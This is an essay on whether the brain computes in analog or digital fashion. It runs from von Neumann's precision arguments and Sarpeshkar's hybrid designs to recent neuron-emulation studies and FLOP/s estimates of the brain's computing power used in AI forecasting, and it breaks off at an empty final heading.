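# Analog and digital computation in the brain, and estimates of the brain's computing power for AI forecasting

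## What analog and digital mean in a neuron, and von Neumann's answer (1945–1958)

The human brain is a network of tens of billions of nerve cells, or neurons, which pass signals to one another electrically and chemically. Since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, mathematicians and neuroscientists have argued about whether the brain is more like a digital computer, which works on distinct symbols such as 0 and 1, or an analog one, which works on physical quantities such as voltages. The argument also matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters start by estimating the computing power a machine would need to do what a brain does, so they must decide how much arithmetic a computer needs to imitate each event in a neuron. A pulse that either occurs or does not seems to need little, but a voltage that varies smoothly at thousands of places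 in one cell may need much more.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design early digital computers, worked on comparing them with the brain from the mid-1940s until his death in 1957.

### One signal, from cell to cell

A typical neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre called the axon. The end of the axon meets another cell, usually on a dendrite, at a narrow junction called a synapse.

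When a pulse reaches the end of an axon, the ending releases a small amount of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and opens channels in the membrane of the receiving cell. Charged atoms flow through the channels and shift the voltage across the membrane, often by less than a thousandth of a volt. This shift is called a graded potential because it can take any size within a range, depending on how much transmitter arrived and how many channels opened. It shrinks as it spreads along the dendrite and soon fades.

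Many synapses act on the cell at once, and their graded potentials combine in the dendrites and the cell body. Some raise the voltage and others hold it down. If the combined voltage near the start of the axon passes a threshold, the membrane there produces a spike (an action potential), a pulse that lasts about a millisecond and has roughly the same height every time. Otherwise, no spike travels down the axon. Each stretch of axon regenerates the spike, so it reaches the far end without shrinking. There it triggers the release of transmitter, which produces a graded potential in the next cell.

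### Two meanings of "analog"

Von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, defined an analog machine as one that represents a number by a physical quantity, such as the angle of a disk or the strength of a current. It can add two numbers by merging two currents. A digital machine represents a number as a row of digits, and each digit by markers with only a few possible forms, such as a pulse that is present or absent on a given wire. Addition then follows rules of logic. In binary, the sum digit is 1 if the two digits differ, and the machine carries a 1 if both are 1. A pulse that has weakened a little still counts as a 1, and parts of the machine restore pulses to standard size and shape as they pass along.

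People also use "analog" for anything that varies continuously, which is different from representing a quantity by magnitude. A mercury thermometer does both, since the mercury's length varies continuously and represents the temperature. A clock whose second hand jumps still represents time by magnitude, because the hand's angle grows with the time elapsed, even though it has only sixty positions. Neurons can likewise combine discrete steps with representation by magnitude. Spikes are discrete events, but many sensory neurons fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger, so their firing rate represents the stimulus's strength.

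The confusion is old. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*, an essay on the history of the debate, describes a conference in March 1950 at which the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard argued that the nervous system is more analog than digital. In the discussion, participants including von Neumann used "analog" and "digital" in at least three ways: for continuous and discrete variables, for ways of coding information, and for the two existing types of computer. The logician Walter Pitts remarked that digital and analogical devices were defined independently and were not logical opposites. Turing wrote the same year that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, but he did not go so far as to call it an analog computer.

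Every physical quantity is noisy, so a signal's precision matters more than whether it is continuous. Von Neumann noted in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, that any analog machine that multiplies two numbers produces their product plus a small unknown error. Precision is the number of levels that can be told apart despite the noise. Engineers express it in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of that number. A voltage with 100 distinguishable levels has a precision of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of levels.

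Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two floating-point numbers, which computers store as a string of digits with a movable point. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, or about seven decimal digits.

### Digital at first sight, mixed on inspection

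In 1943 Pitts and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued that neurons are equivalent to logic gates, mainly because a neuron either fires or does not. Von Neumann borrowed their notation in 1945 for his design of a general-purpose electronic computer. McCulloch still held the digital view in 1948, when he called the nervous system a logical machine "par excellence" in *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, but von Neumann was more cautious about it.

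Von Neumann did think the nervous system "prima facie digital". A nerve pulse is nearly the same whatever set it off, so its presence can stand for 1 and its absence for 0. A neuron with two incoming axons performs the logical operation "and" if it fires only when both deliver a pulse at about the same time, and "or" if one pulse is enough. Combinations of these cells and cells that perform "not" can carry out any logical operation.

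The trouble starts with what happens between the pulses. In the 1948 lecture von Neumann took the control of blood pressure as his example. A nerve senses the pressure and sends a train of impulses, which is a digital step. Impulses make muscles contract, and the contraction changes the flow of blood, which is a matter of hydraulics and hence analog. The new pressure acts on the nerve again, and the loop closes. Other chains of this kind run through chemicals in the bloodstream. In the book he added the genes, which he counted as digital parts that act by way of enzymes, an analog effect. A process in the body may thus switch between digital and analog several times, and this alternation is what he chiefly meant by a mixed system. (The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar later proposed a hybrid of a similar kind inside the brain's own circuits.)

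Most of these analog steps lie outside the neuron, but he knew of graded behaviour inside it as well. A stimulus too weak to cause a spike produces a response proportional to its strength, and a somewhat stronger one produces a response that still varies continuously but not proportionally. In the book he listed more complications. Two pulses can add up without coinciding exactly, and the period within which they do has no sharp end. A cell that has just fired needs a stronger stimulus to fire again. The position of the active synapses on the cell may matter as well as their number.

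Von Neumann still treated the neuron as a digital part because engineers' switches are not purely digital either. A vacuum tube or an electromechanical relay is a complicated analog mechanism that behaves in an all-or-none way only under suitable conditions. He therefore proposed to call a part all-or-none if it behaves that way under the conditions in which it is normally used. He conceded that this test relies on common sense about what a part is for, and he adopted it as a working hypothesis to keep the discussion simple. The test works well for the axon but is less convincing for the dendrites, because adding up graded potentials is part of a dendrite's normal use.

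By the time of the book, von Neumann thought that the complications might have no function, or might play an analog or mixed role in a system that was probably still mainly digital. In either case, he reasoned, if a cell responds to particular combinations of synapses, one should count synapses instead of cells as the basic working parts, which raises the count by a factor of 10 to 100.

### How precise is a nerve?

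Von Neumann's figures for precision, with their equivalents in bits, are these:

| Device | Smallest distinguishable step | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical analog machine (1948 lecture) | about 1 part in 100 | 6.6 |
| Electrical analog machine (1958 book) | 1 part in 1,000 at best, as a rule | 10 |
| Mechanical analog machine | 1 part in 10,000 to 100,000 | 13 to 17 |
| Twelve-decimal digital machine | 1 part in 10¹² | 40 |
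| Pulse rate in a nerve fibre | 1 part in 100 to 1,000 | 6.6 to 10 |

A digital machine makes errors because it has to round off long products, but its precision is easier to increase than an analog machine's. Going from twelve decimals to thirteen takes roughly 8 per cent more equipment and slows the machine by about as much, whereas no one in the 1950s could improve the precision of a mechanical analog machine from 1 part in 100,000 to 1 part in a million.

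The entry for nerves is based on how sensory fibres signal intensity. They fire in nearly regular trains, usually of 50 to 200 pulses per second, and fire faster for a stronger stimulus. Von Neumann concluded that this allows a precision of only two or three decimals. Even that looks generous given his remark elsewhere in the book that a machine which codes numbers by the density of pulses needs about 100 pulses within its averaging time to reach 1 part in 100. A nerve fibre takes between half a second and two seconds to deliver 100 pulses, and ten times as long to deliver the thousand needed for a third decimal. At 200 pulses per second, it delivers 20 in a tenth of a second, enough for a little over 4 bits. Using many fibres in parallel can recover some of the lost precision (averaging 100 independent ones cuts the random error tenfold), and von Neumann suggested that correlations between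 pulse trains might also carry information.

### Why low precision implies shallow computation

Von Neumann explained that a computer needs twelve decimals, even for problems whose data are good to only three, because it breaks every problem down into very long chains of elementary arithmetic, and errors grow along the chain.

Errors grow in two ways. First, random errors accumulate, but after N operations the total is only about √N times a single error. For errors of 1 part in 10¹² to reach 1 part in 1,000 this way, √N would have to be 10⁹, so N would have to be 10¹⁸. A fast machine of the time, at 20 microseconds per operation, performed only about 10¹⁰ operations in 48 hours, so accumulation cannot explain the need for twelve decimals. Second, later steps may amplify the errors of earlier ones, which can explain it. If every step enlarges an error by just 5 per cent, 425 steps multiply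 it by 1.05⁴²⁵, or about 10⁹.

Von Neumann argued that the brain must also do something like arithmetic, for instance to hold temperature and pressures steady. An engineer building a machine for such complex tasks would want ten or twelve decimals of precision, but nerves supply only two or three. Since the brain nevertheless works, its calculations cannot consist of long chains of steps that each depend on the last. By the same calculation as before, if error grows by 5 per cent per step, a quantity that starts out good to 1 part in 100 is off by about a tenth after 47 steps. His example of a computation with few successive steps was the retina, which reorganizes the visual image considerably in three successive synapses.

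Von Neumann also concluded that the nervous system's notation is "not digital but statistical". It uses pulse rates, in which one missing pulse hardly matters, whereas a missing pulse in a row of binary digits can turn the message into nonsense. On his account, the nervous system gives up arithmetical precision for reliability.

The argument is incomplete because errors need not grow. A circuit with feedback can damp them, and a digital one can remove them. Von Neumann had studied how to remove them in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*. He replaced each wire of a logic circuit with a bundle and added parts that push the bundle back towards all-on or all-off. A bundle counts as yes if at least 93 per cent of its wires are active, and as no if at most 7 per cent are. With switches that fail once in 200 operations, bundles of around 20,000 wires gave the reliability he thought a nervous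 system would need. He noted that nerves are bundles of fibres and that some pools of neurons might do the restoring, though he found the evidence unclear. But this method works only for signals with a few permitted levels. If a rate can take any value, the signal doesn't show which value was correct, so the limit on depth still applies unless feedback limits the errors.

The two meanings of "analog" also explain a disagreement about what von Neumann believed. In a foreword to the book's second edition, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland described the brain as a "massively parallel analog machine". The commentary *Von Neumann on the brain* objects that they overstate the analog side of his account. The text supports this objection for graded electrochemistry, since he never attributed the brain's performance to it. But in the 1952 lectures he did describe pulse rates, with some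 caution, as analog expressions of a number.

### The figure of 10¹¹ bits per second

The book also estimates the size of the brain's memory, in a calculation that one could mistake for an estimate of its computing power. Von Neumann supposed that a standard receptor takes in about 14 distinct impressions per second, counted each as one bit, and treated all of the brain's neurons, 10¹⁰ by his estimate, as receptors. This gives 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits per second. Over a life of 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits of memory, assuming the brain never truly erases anything.

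The figure of 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits per second is a rate of input, and it has no fixed conversion to FLOP/s. In the 1948 lecture, von Neumann estimated that multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes about 30 × 30, or roughly 1,000, elementary binary steps. If each incoming bit counts as one such step, the brain's input matches 1.4 × 10⁸ multiplications per second. Counting each bit as a whole FLOP gives a figure a thousand times higher. Neither conversion is justified, because the number of bits that reach a cell does not determine what the cell does with them. Storing a bit takes no arithmetic, while simulating in detail the dendrite that received it may take a great deal.

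*Probabilistic Logics* gives a figure closer to a count of operations. To work out how reliable the brain's parts must be, von Neumann assumed that it has 10¹³ basic organs, a number chosen to allow for synapses and other sub-units, and that each is active 10 times per second on average. That makes 10¹⁴ events per second, about 700 times the input rate in the book. But each event is the action of a switch, and he did not say how many arithmetic operations a computer would need to imitate one.

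## Sarpeshkar's hybrid brain and the evidence for graded signals (1998–2019)

Von Neumann inferred from the low precision of nerves that the brain cannot carry out long chains of dependent calculations. Forty years later, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar described a way to carry out such chains with equally imprecise parts. For his doctorate at Caltech, he had built an electronic cochlea, a chain of 117 analog stages that processes sound somewhat as the inner ear does and uses less than half a milliwatt. In his thesis, *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (1997), and his paper *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), he argued that the most efficient form of computation mixes analog and digital, and that the brain probably uses this mixture.

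### What precision costs

An analog circuit gets some of its arithmetic from physics. It can add numbers by merging currents, and it can multiply because the charge a current delivers equals the current times how long it flows. A digital circuit uses its transistors only as switches and has to build addition out of logic. In a patent first filed in September 1998, *Analog computation device using separated analog signals*, Sarpeshkar wrote that adding two 8-bit numbers digitally typically takes 224 transistors.

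This advantage shrinks as the required precision rises. For each extra bit, the noise must fall by half. Random noise falls only with the square root of the number of electrons or molecules that carry the signal, or of the time spent averaging. Halving it therefore takes four times the resources. A digital circuit needs only a little more equipment for each extra bit, as von Neumann had noted for decimals. In simplified form, for a fixed speed and a simple operation such as addition, the power or area needed for N bits is:

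- analog: a × 4ᴺ
- digital: d × N

Here a and d are constants that depend on the technology. Going from 8 to 16 bits multiplies the analog cost by 4⁸, or about 65,000, and the digital cost by two, which are the figures Sarpeshkar gives in the patent. (Some digital operations grow faster than N. Multiplication by the ordinary method grows roughly as N².)

Since a is usually far smaller than d, analog computation needs fewer resources than digital at low precision and more at high precision. If the two need the same amount at 8 bits, by these formulas analog needs a twelfth as much as digital at 6 bits and about 13 times as much at 10.

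The precision at which digital computation starts to use fewer resources than analog depends on the hardware. Sarpeshkar (2014), in *Analog synthetic biology*, calculated this crossover for yeast cells that add two numbers by making proteins. An analog adder needs two genes that produce the same protein, whatever the precision, while a 10-bit digital adder needs 163 logic gates. Analog addition took less energy up to nearly 10 bits and fewer protein molecules up to nearly 8. If a digital "1" takes 2,000 molecules instead of the assumed 20,000, the energy crossover drops to about 7 bits. Sarpeshkar expected the crossover to be different in neurons, so the yeast figures don't directly apply to the brain. They suggest, however, that a biological crossover may lie above the 2 to 5 bits at which he thought cells usually compute.

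### Many coarse wires

Sarpeshkar's solution was to split a precise number among several imprecise wires. In the patent's example, an 8-bit quantity goes onto two wires with 4 bits each, or four wires with 2 bits each, and a separate analog circuit works on each part. This greatly reduces the resources needed, because they grow exponentially with the number of bits per analog wire. But each wire also needs circuits to exchange carries with its neighbours and clean up its signal, so there is an optimal number of wires. The table shows this trade-off for 8 bits, assuming that a wire carrying b bits uses 4ᵇ units of resources plus a fixed overhead. The two overhead values are invented to show how the optimum changes.

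| Arrangement | Total cost, overhead 100 per wire | Total cost, overhead 1,000 per wire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wire, 8 bits | 65,636 | 66,536 |
| 2 wires, 4 bits each | 712 | 2,512 |
| 4 wires, 2 bits each | 464 | 4,064 |
| 8 wires, 1 bit each | 832 | 8,032 |

The carries can work much like a neuron. In one version of the circuit, incoming current charges a capacitor. When the charge reaches a threshold, the capacitor resets and sends a spike that raises the neighbouring wire's charge by a fixed step. The charge is analog, and the spikes are a digital count of overflows. If four overflows fill the neighbour, the wires together hold a number in base 4.

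Noise would still build up along a chain of analog stages, so the design restores the signal every few stages. A restorer compares the voltage with fixed thresholds and replaces it with the nearest of a few permitted levels. If the levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a 2 that has drifted to 2.3 goes back to 2, but one that has drifted to 2.6 becomes a 3, and no later stage can detect the mistake.

Signals therefore have to be restored before too much noise builds up. Suppose each stage adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After twelve stages without restoration, the noise has carried about 15 per cent of the middle values past a threshold. With restoration after every third stage, about 0.4 per cent cross a threshold before each restoration, which adds up to less than 2 per cent over the twelve stages.

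This gets around von Neumann's limit on depth by giving analog signals a small set of correct values to return to, but each restoration loses anything between those levels. In *Hybrid Analog-Digital Architectures For Neuromorphic Systems*, Douglas, Mahowald and Martin had proposed a different remedy based on the visual cortex. They suggested that groups of cortical neurons use feedback to pull each cell's signal back to an appropriate analog value, without rounding it to a fixed level.

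Sarpeshkar argues that the brain is a hybrid on the grounds of efficiency. His argument is a good reason to expect that evolution found something similar. But a neuron that follows his scheme would have to restore its graded signals to particular levels, and the efficiency comparison is not evidence that any neuron does this.

### Operations per joule

Sarpeshkar took the brain's power consumption to be 12 W and thought its hybrid, distributed design was an underappreciated reason the figure was so low. He estimated that the brain performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which works out to about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. A molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, releases about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so each operation uses the energy of nearly 40,000 ATP molecules.

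The operations are events at synapses, not FLOPs. In each one, an arriving spike changes the current in the receiving cell. If the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each performs an average of 4 to 36 operations per second. The energy figure is an average that includes all the power the brain uses, such as for sending spikes along axons and keeping idle cells charged.

Efficiency measured this way depends on what counts as one operation. At von Neumann's assumed 10¹⁴ switching events per second, the same brain running on the same 12 W would use 36 times as much energy per event. Counting each synaptic event as ten arithmetic operations would make the brain look ten times as efficient. So one can't conclude from this figure that analog steps save energy without also knowing how much energy a digital circuit would need to reproduce one synaptic event.

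### Graded signals that reach the synapse

Some neurons signal without spikes. Photoreceptors in the vertebrate retina release transmitter in amounts that vary smoothly with their voltage, and *Antidromic Analog Signaling* cites them as an exception to the rule that a synapse releases transmitter only when a spike arrives. They can work this way partly because their signals travel only a fraction of a millimetre. In neurons with long axons, graded potentials were usually thought to matter only up to the point where a spike starts, with signalling beyond that point depending only on the number and timing of spikes.

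Two experiments in 2006 showed that this is not quite true in mammals. Shu, Hasenstaub and colleagues (2006), in *Modulation of intracortical synaptic potentials by presynaptic somatic membrane potential*, recorded from 28 pairs of connected neurons, with the cells in each pair no more than 60 micrometres apart, in slices of ferret prefrontal cortex. They triggered spikes in the sending cell, first at its resting voltage of about −62 millivolts and then while holding it near its firing threshold, at about −48 millivolts. In 18 of the 28 pairs, spikes triggered near threshold produced a significantly larger response in the receiving cell than spikes triggered at rest. The median increase in those 18 pairs was 29 per cent. The increases ranged from 12 to 69 per cent, apart from one outlier of 194 per cent.

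Alle and Geiger (2006), in *Combined Analog and Action Potential Coding in Hippocampal Mossy Fibers*, used synaptic input instead of a steady current from an electrode, which is an artificial stimulus. They recorded from slices of rat hippocampus, where some axons have endings large enough to record from directly. When they stimulated the inputs to a cell's dendrites too weakly to cause a spike, a voltage change averaging 4.3 millivolts appeared at the axon's ending and lasted about a tenth of a second. Its size fell with distance x from the cell body roughly as 22 mV × e^(−x/430 µm), a loss of 63 per cent every 430 micrometres. Drugs that blocked local activity around the ending barely reduced the voltage change, which ruled out a source close by.

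This graded voltage change had no detectable effect on the receiving cell on its own. But when a spike followed 10 to 20 milliseconds after the voltage peaked, the response was on average 1.43 times as large as after a spike alone.

How it does so at this synapse is unsettled. Alle and Geiger found no detectable change in the spike's shape or in the calcium current that normally triggers release. Kamiya (2022), in *Modeling analysis of subthreshold voltage signaling along hippocampal mossy fiber axons*, simulated the same axon and found that the preceding voltage change should reduce the peak calcium current during the spike by about 10 per cent. Kamiya suggests that a very small inflow of calcium before the spike prepares the ending to release more.

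### How far the effect extends

The effect was found in other animals before it was found in mammals. Zbili and Debanne (2019), in *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission*, trace it to work on the squid's giant synapse in 1958, the year von Neumann's book appeared. Their review collects several dozen studies and distinguishes two effects. At many mammalian synapses, raising the sending cell's voltage before a spike strengthens transmission by 30 to 100 per cent. This usually takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds, because it depends on slow changes in potassium channels or a gradual build-up of calcium. At some synapses, lowering the voltage before a spike strengthens transmission by 10 to 100 per cent. This takes only 15 to 50 milliseconds, because it depends on sodium channels that recover quickly and make the next spike taller. Both effects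 can occur at the same synapse.

Zbili and Debanne conclude that neuroscientists should stop treating spikes as purely digital events. There is good evidence for this in the case of a spike's height and width. The spike's shape varies with recent firing, chemical signals and voltage, and small changes in shape can greatly affect transmitter release because release depends steeply on calcium. A few synapses are exceptions. For example, at one large synapse in the auditory brainstem, spikes keep almost the same shape even during rapid firing in a living animal.

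Distance limits the effect much more. The voltage change shrinks by 63 per cent over 200 to 500 micrometres in one class of hippocampal neuron and over 500 to 1,000 micrometres in large cortical cells. If it shrinks that much every 500 micrometres, only about 2 per cent is left after 2 millimetres, and practically nothing after the several centimetres that separate many brain areas. Researchers found the effect between neighbouring cells in the hippocampal region CA3 but not at those cells' connections to the next region, CA1. Most of these recordings come from animals two to four weeks old, whose axons were not yet fully insulated, so the effect may reach further in adults. Transmitters that act directly on an axon's ending can also change its voltage, however far away the cell body is.

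The slow form can't carry much information. Suppose the receiving cell could distinguish four response sizes and the sender could change the size once a second, which is generous for the slower synapses. The graded signal would then add 2 bits per second to that connection. The fast form could add more.

The slow form may help keep transmission steady rather than carry a message. During some phases of sleep, whole networks of cortical cells depolarize together, meaning their voltages move towards the firing threshold. Zbili and Debanne point out that this weakens excitatory synapses by about 1.5 per cent per millivolt, because the receiving cell's higher voltage leaves less force to drive current in. The graded effect strengthens them by about 1 per cent per millivolt, which would offset about two thirds of the loss.

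### The spike as a converter

If graded signals from the cell body mostly fade within a millimetre or so, spikes have to carry any graded quantity that goes further. In *Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D Converter*, Chklovskii and Soudry proposed that the neuron translates its analog input into spikes much as a common type of analog-to-digital converter does. They noted that dendrites smooth out fluctuations faster than about 30 cycles per second, yet the spike-generating mechanism can follow inputs up to about 300. Such precise timing would seem wasteful for a slowly changing input unless the neuron uses the timing of all-or-none pulses to convey the size of a smooth current.

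The simplest version of the converter adds up its input until the total reaches a threshold, then emits a pulse, subtracts the threshold and carries the remainder forward. If the input is 0.3 of a threshold per time step, pulses come at steps 4, 7 and 10, so ten steps contain exactly three. A converter that fired at random with a probability of 0.3 per step would also average three pulses in ten steps, but the count would typically be off by one or two. With the running total, the error in the count stays below one pulse however long one averages, so the relative error falls in inverse proportion to the averaging time, rather than to its square root as with random firing.

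Chklovskii and Soudry tested the idea on existing recordings from ferret visual cortex, mouse olfactory cells and fruit-fly smell receptors. They compared the current entering each cell with a reconstruction made by smoothing the cell's spike train. The real neurons encoded slow signals more accurately than either a random spike generator or the simple converter just described. The reconstruction accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the current.

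That is good evidence that spike timing preserves information about a graded input, but the precision is modest. The remaining 20 to 40 per cent of variance means an error about half the size of the signal's typical variation, so a reader of one spike train could distinguish only about two levels at any moment. More precision would require averaging over time or over many cells. The figures also come from neurons that were firing fast. The method fails at low rates, because a current too weak to reach the threshold produces no spikes to reconstruct it from.

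This partly supports Sarpeshkar's hybrid. The cell body turns an analog current into pulses, and the next synapse turns the pulses back into a current, so each neuron contains both kinds of step. The axon also restores each pulse to nearly full height, which protects the signal in transit. But the conversion does not round the current to a discrete level, as his restorer does. If noise in the dendrites has pushed the current from 2.0 to 2.3, the pulses encode 2.3, although Chklovskii and Soudry suggest that the threshold may filter out some weak noise. Von Neumann's limit on depth would therefore still apply to a chain of such neurons unless feedback or some other mechanism corrected the values.

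### Neither, or analog after all

Philosophers looking at much the same biology disagree about whether the brain is an analog computer. In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue that neural computation is neither digital nor analog but a kind of its own. They define digital computation as working on strings of digits and analog computation as working on continuous variables. In *Toward Analog Neural Computation* (2018), the philosopher Corey Maley agrees that the brain is not digital but argues that it may well be an analog computer. He counts a representation as analog if its magnitude grows or shrinks with the quantity it stands for, whether smoothly or in steps.

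A sensory fibre might fire 50 times a second under light pressure and 200 times under heavy pressure. Piccinini and Bahar can point out that this signal isn't a continuous variable, because it consists of separate spikes. It isn't a string of digits either, because adding or removing a spike changes the rate by the same amount wherever the spike falls. Maley can reply that the rate represents the pressure by magnitude, like a clock's second hand that moves in jumps.

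They agree about how the fibre behaves, so most of this dispute is about which definition of "analog" to use. Maley's is closer to how engineers used analog machines, some of which moved in steps. It fits less well where the brain represents something by which cell is active. In the hippocampus, for example, some cells each fire when an animal is in a particular place, and the place does not correspond to a larger or smaller magnitude. Someone who wants to imitate the sensory fibre on a digital computer needs to know its precision, and both descriptions are compatible with 3 bits or 10.

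Graded potentials are harder to fit into Piccinini and Bahar's account, because a photoreceptor's voltage is an analog signal by their own definition. They can treat it as an exception, since their claim is about typical neural signals, by which they mean spike trains. But between one spike train and the next, continuous voltages always combine in a dendrite. Their conclusion holds for the whole process only if those voltages count as part of the machinery that produces the signals, not as signals the neuron computes with.

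On Maley's view, a photoreceptor's voltage is clearly an analog representation, because it varies with the brightness of the light and the next cell responds to those changes. The voltages that Shu and colleagues and Alle and Geiger found in axons are a less clear case. Both experiments showed that the size of the voltage changes the effect of a spike, but to be an analog representation, the voltage must also stand for some quantity that the receiving circuit uses. If it mainly keeps synapses at a constant strength while the whole network's voltage shifts, it gives the receiving cell no information.

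## New estimates and their weight in AI forecasts (2020–2026)

A program can replace a neuron if it turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing spikes. Researchers can then count the arithmetic the program needs without deciding which of the neuron's voltages count as representations. Since 2020, two groups have built such programs using artificial neural networks, and the second group's network needed about a thousandth of the arithmetic that the first's did.

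### Imitating a single neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to imitate a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron of the cortex. They used a detailed simulation of the cell because nobody can yet record all the inputs of a living one. The network had to predict the voltage at the cell body and the cell's own spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the spikes arriving at 1,278 inputs. An accurate network needed seven layers with 128 channels each.

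Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calculated the computation needed to run such a network. Every millisecond, the first layer performs about 5.7 million multiply-add operations, and the other six together perform about 3.4 million. Rounding the total up to 10 million and counting two FLOPs per operation gives 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a brain of 10¹¹ cells. This is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's preferred range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That range rests mainly on an estimate that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second and that each takes 1 to 100 FLOPs to model.

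Most of the difficulty came from one type of channel, the NMDA receptor, which lets more current through when the membrane around it is already depolarized. A spike's effect therefore depends on the graded voltage that other synapses have just produced, so the program can't just add up the inputs. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these currents from the simulation, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that graded potentials can make a neuron much harder to imitate. But Carlsmith gave the total of 2 × 10²¹ little weight, partly because Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough to imitate the neuron.

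Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with a few thousand parameters (adjustable numbers), where the seven-layer network used about 10 million. The seven-layer network has no memory, so it must reprocess a stretch of past input every millisecond. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron carries about 20 numbers forward from one millisecond to the next, each fading at its own rate, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. A small network uses the new input and the current values to update these numbers. The "branch" version, which has fewer parameters, first adds together the inputs on each stretch of dendrite.

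The table compares these models. The accuracy score is the probability that a model rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond that contains one than in a randomly chosen millisecond that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The last column is based on an assumed two FLOPs per parameter per millisecond and 10¹¹ identical cells.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy score | FLOP/s for a brain |
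|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire (one fading voltage and a threshold) | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Branch ELM, smaller version | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Branch ELM | 8,104 | about 0.992 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ELM | 53,000 | above 0.991 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Seven-layer network | 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10²¹ |

The estimate fell more than a thousandfold for the same cell, so most of the original figure came from the kind of network used to imitate the neuron. The newer figure may also be too high. About 4,500 of the 8,104 parameters are synaptic weights, and a program could skip each one until a spike arrives. It would have to use the remaining 3,600 every millisecond because they track the cell's graded state. For 10¹¹ cells, those 3,600 parameters would require about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

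Treating every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell also inflates the total. Roughly four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few inputs. Applying the 8,104-parameter model only to the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex gives 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, not far above Carlsmith's range.

Other considerations could raise the figure. The ELM neuron imitates a simulation, which may leave out things that matter in a living cell, and it was tested on artificial input patterns. It doesn't reproduce how the cell learns. The branch version also relies on information about which inputs are neighbours on the dendrite, and is less accurate without it.

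It is also unclear how much accuracy a working brain model needs. Carlsmith guessed that firing rates are enough in many parts of the brain, in which case the exact timing of each spike matters less. A neuron also doesn't have all the abilities of the network that predicts it. Carlsmith pointed out that a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though predicting the hurricane may take a supercomputer.

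In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested whether a network with a fixed number of parameters does better with many simple neurons or fewer of these complicated neurons. They trained networks of ELM neurons to add spoken digits encoded as spikes and to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. Networks between these extremes did best. On the text task, the best network had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each, and with four times the parameters, the best had 1,024 neurons with 25 each. The pattern also held when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead.

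Those numbers are close to the 10 to 20 memory units needed to match the cortical cell in the earlier paper. This is some evidence that a neuron's graded internal state helps it compute. A machine may not need equally complicated units, though, since adding more neurons of any kind also improved performance.

### Two scenarios for a whole brain

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) chose two levels of detail for simulating the brain and estimated the hardware each would need. The simple scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The moderately complex scenario divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and uses synapses that strengthen or weaken with recent use.

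They put the simple neuron at 4 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond, and a single compartment with ion channels at a few hundred to well over a thousand. From these unit costs one can make a rough estimate for 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, assuming 1,000 FLOPs per compartment and 1 to 10 FLOPs for each update of a synapse:

| Part of the model | Simple scenario, FLOP/s | Moderately complex scenario, FLOP/s |
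|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses, updated every millisecond | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses, updated only when a spike arrives | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |

The last row assumes that each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, as Carlsmith does. In the simple scenario, a program can often update only when a spike arrives without changing the result. If the effects of all the synapses on a cell fade at the same rate, the program can add them into one running total for the whole cell. Updating at every spike instead of every time step then lowers the estimate by a factor of a hundred or more. The choice matters less in the complex scenario, because the compartments' voltages need constant updating anyway.

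Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computation needed for each time step, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. They concluded that emulating a human brain would require a large cluster of chips, but no more than a system like xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 processors have a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Memory and the links between chips are likely to be tighter limits than processing speed, since both have improved much more slowly. Neither scenario includes long-term changes in synapses, so these emulations could not form new memories.

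### From a brain to a training run

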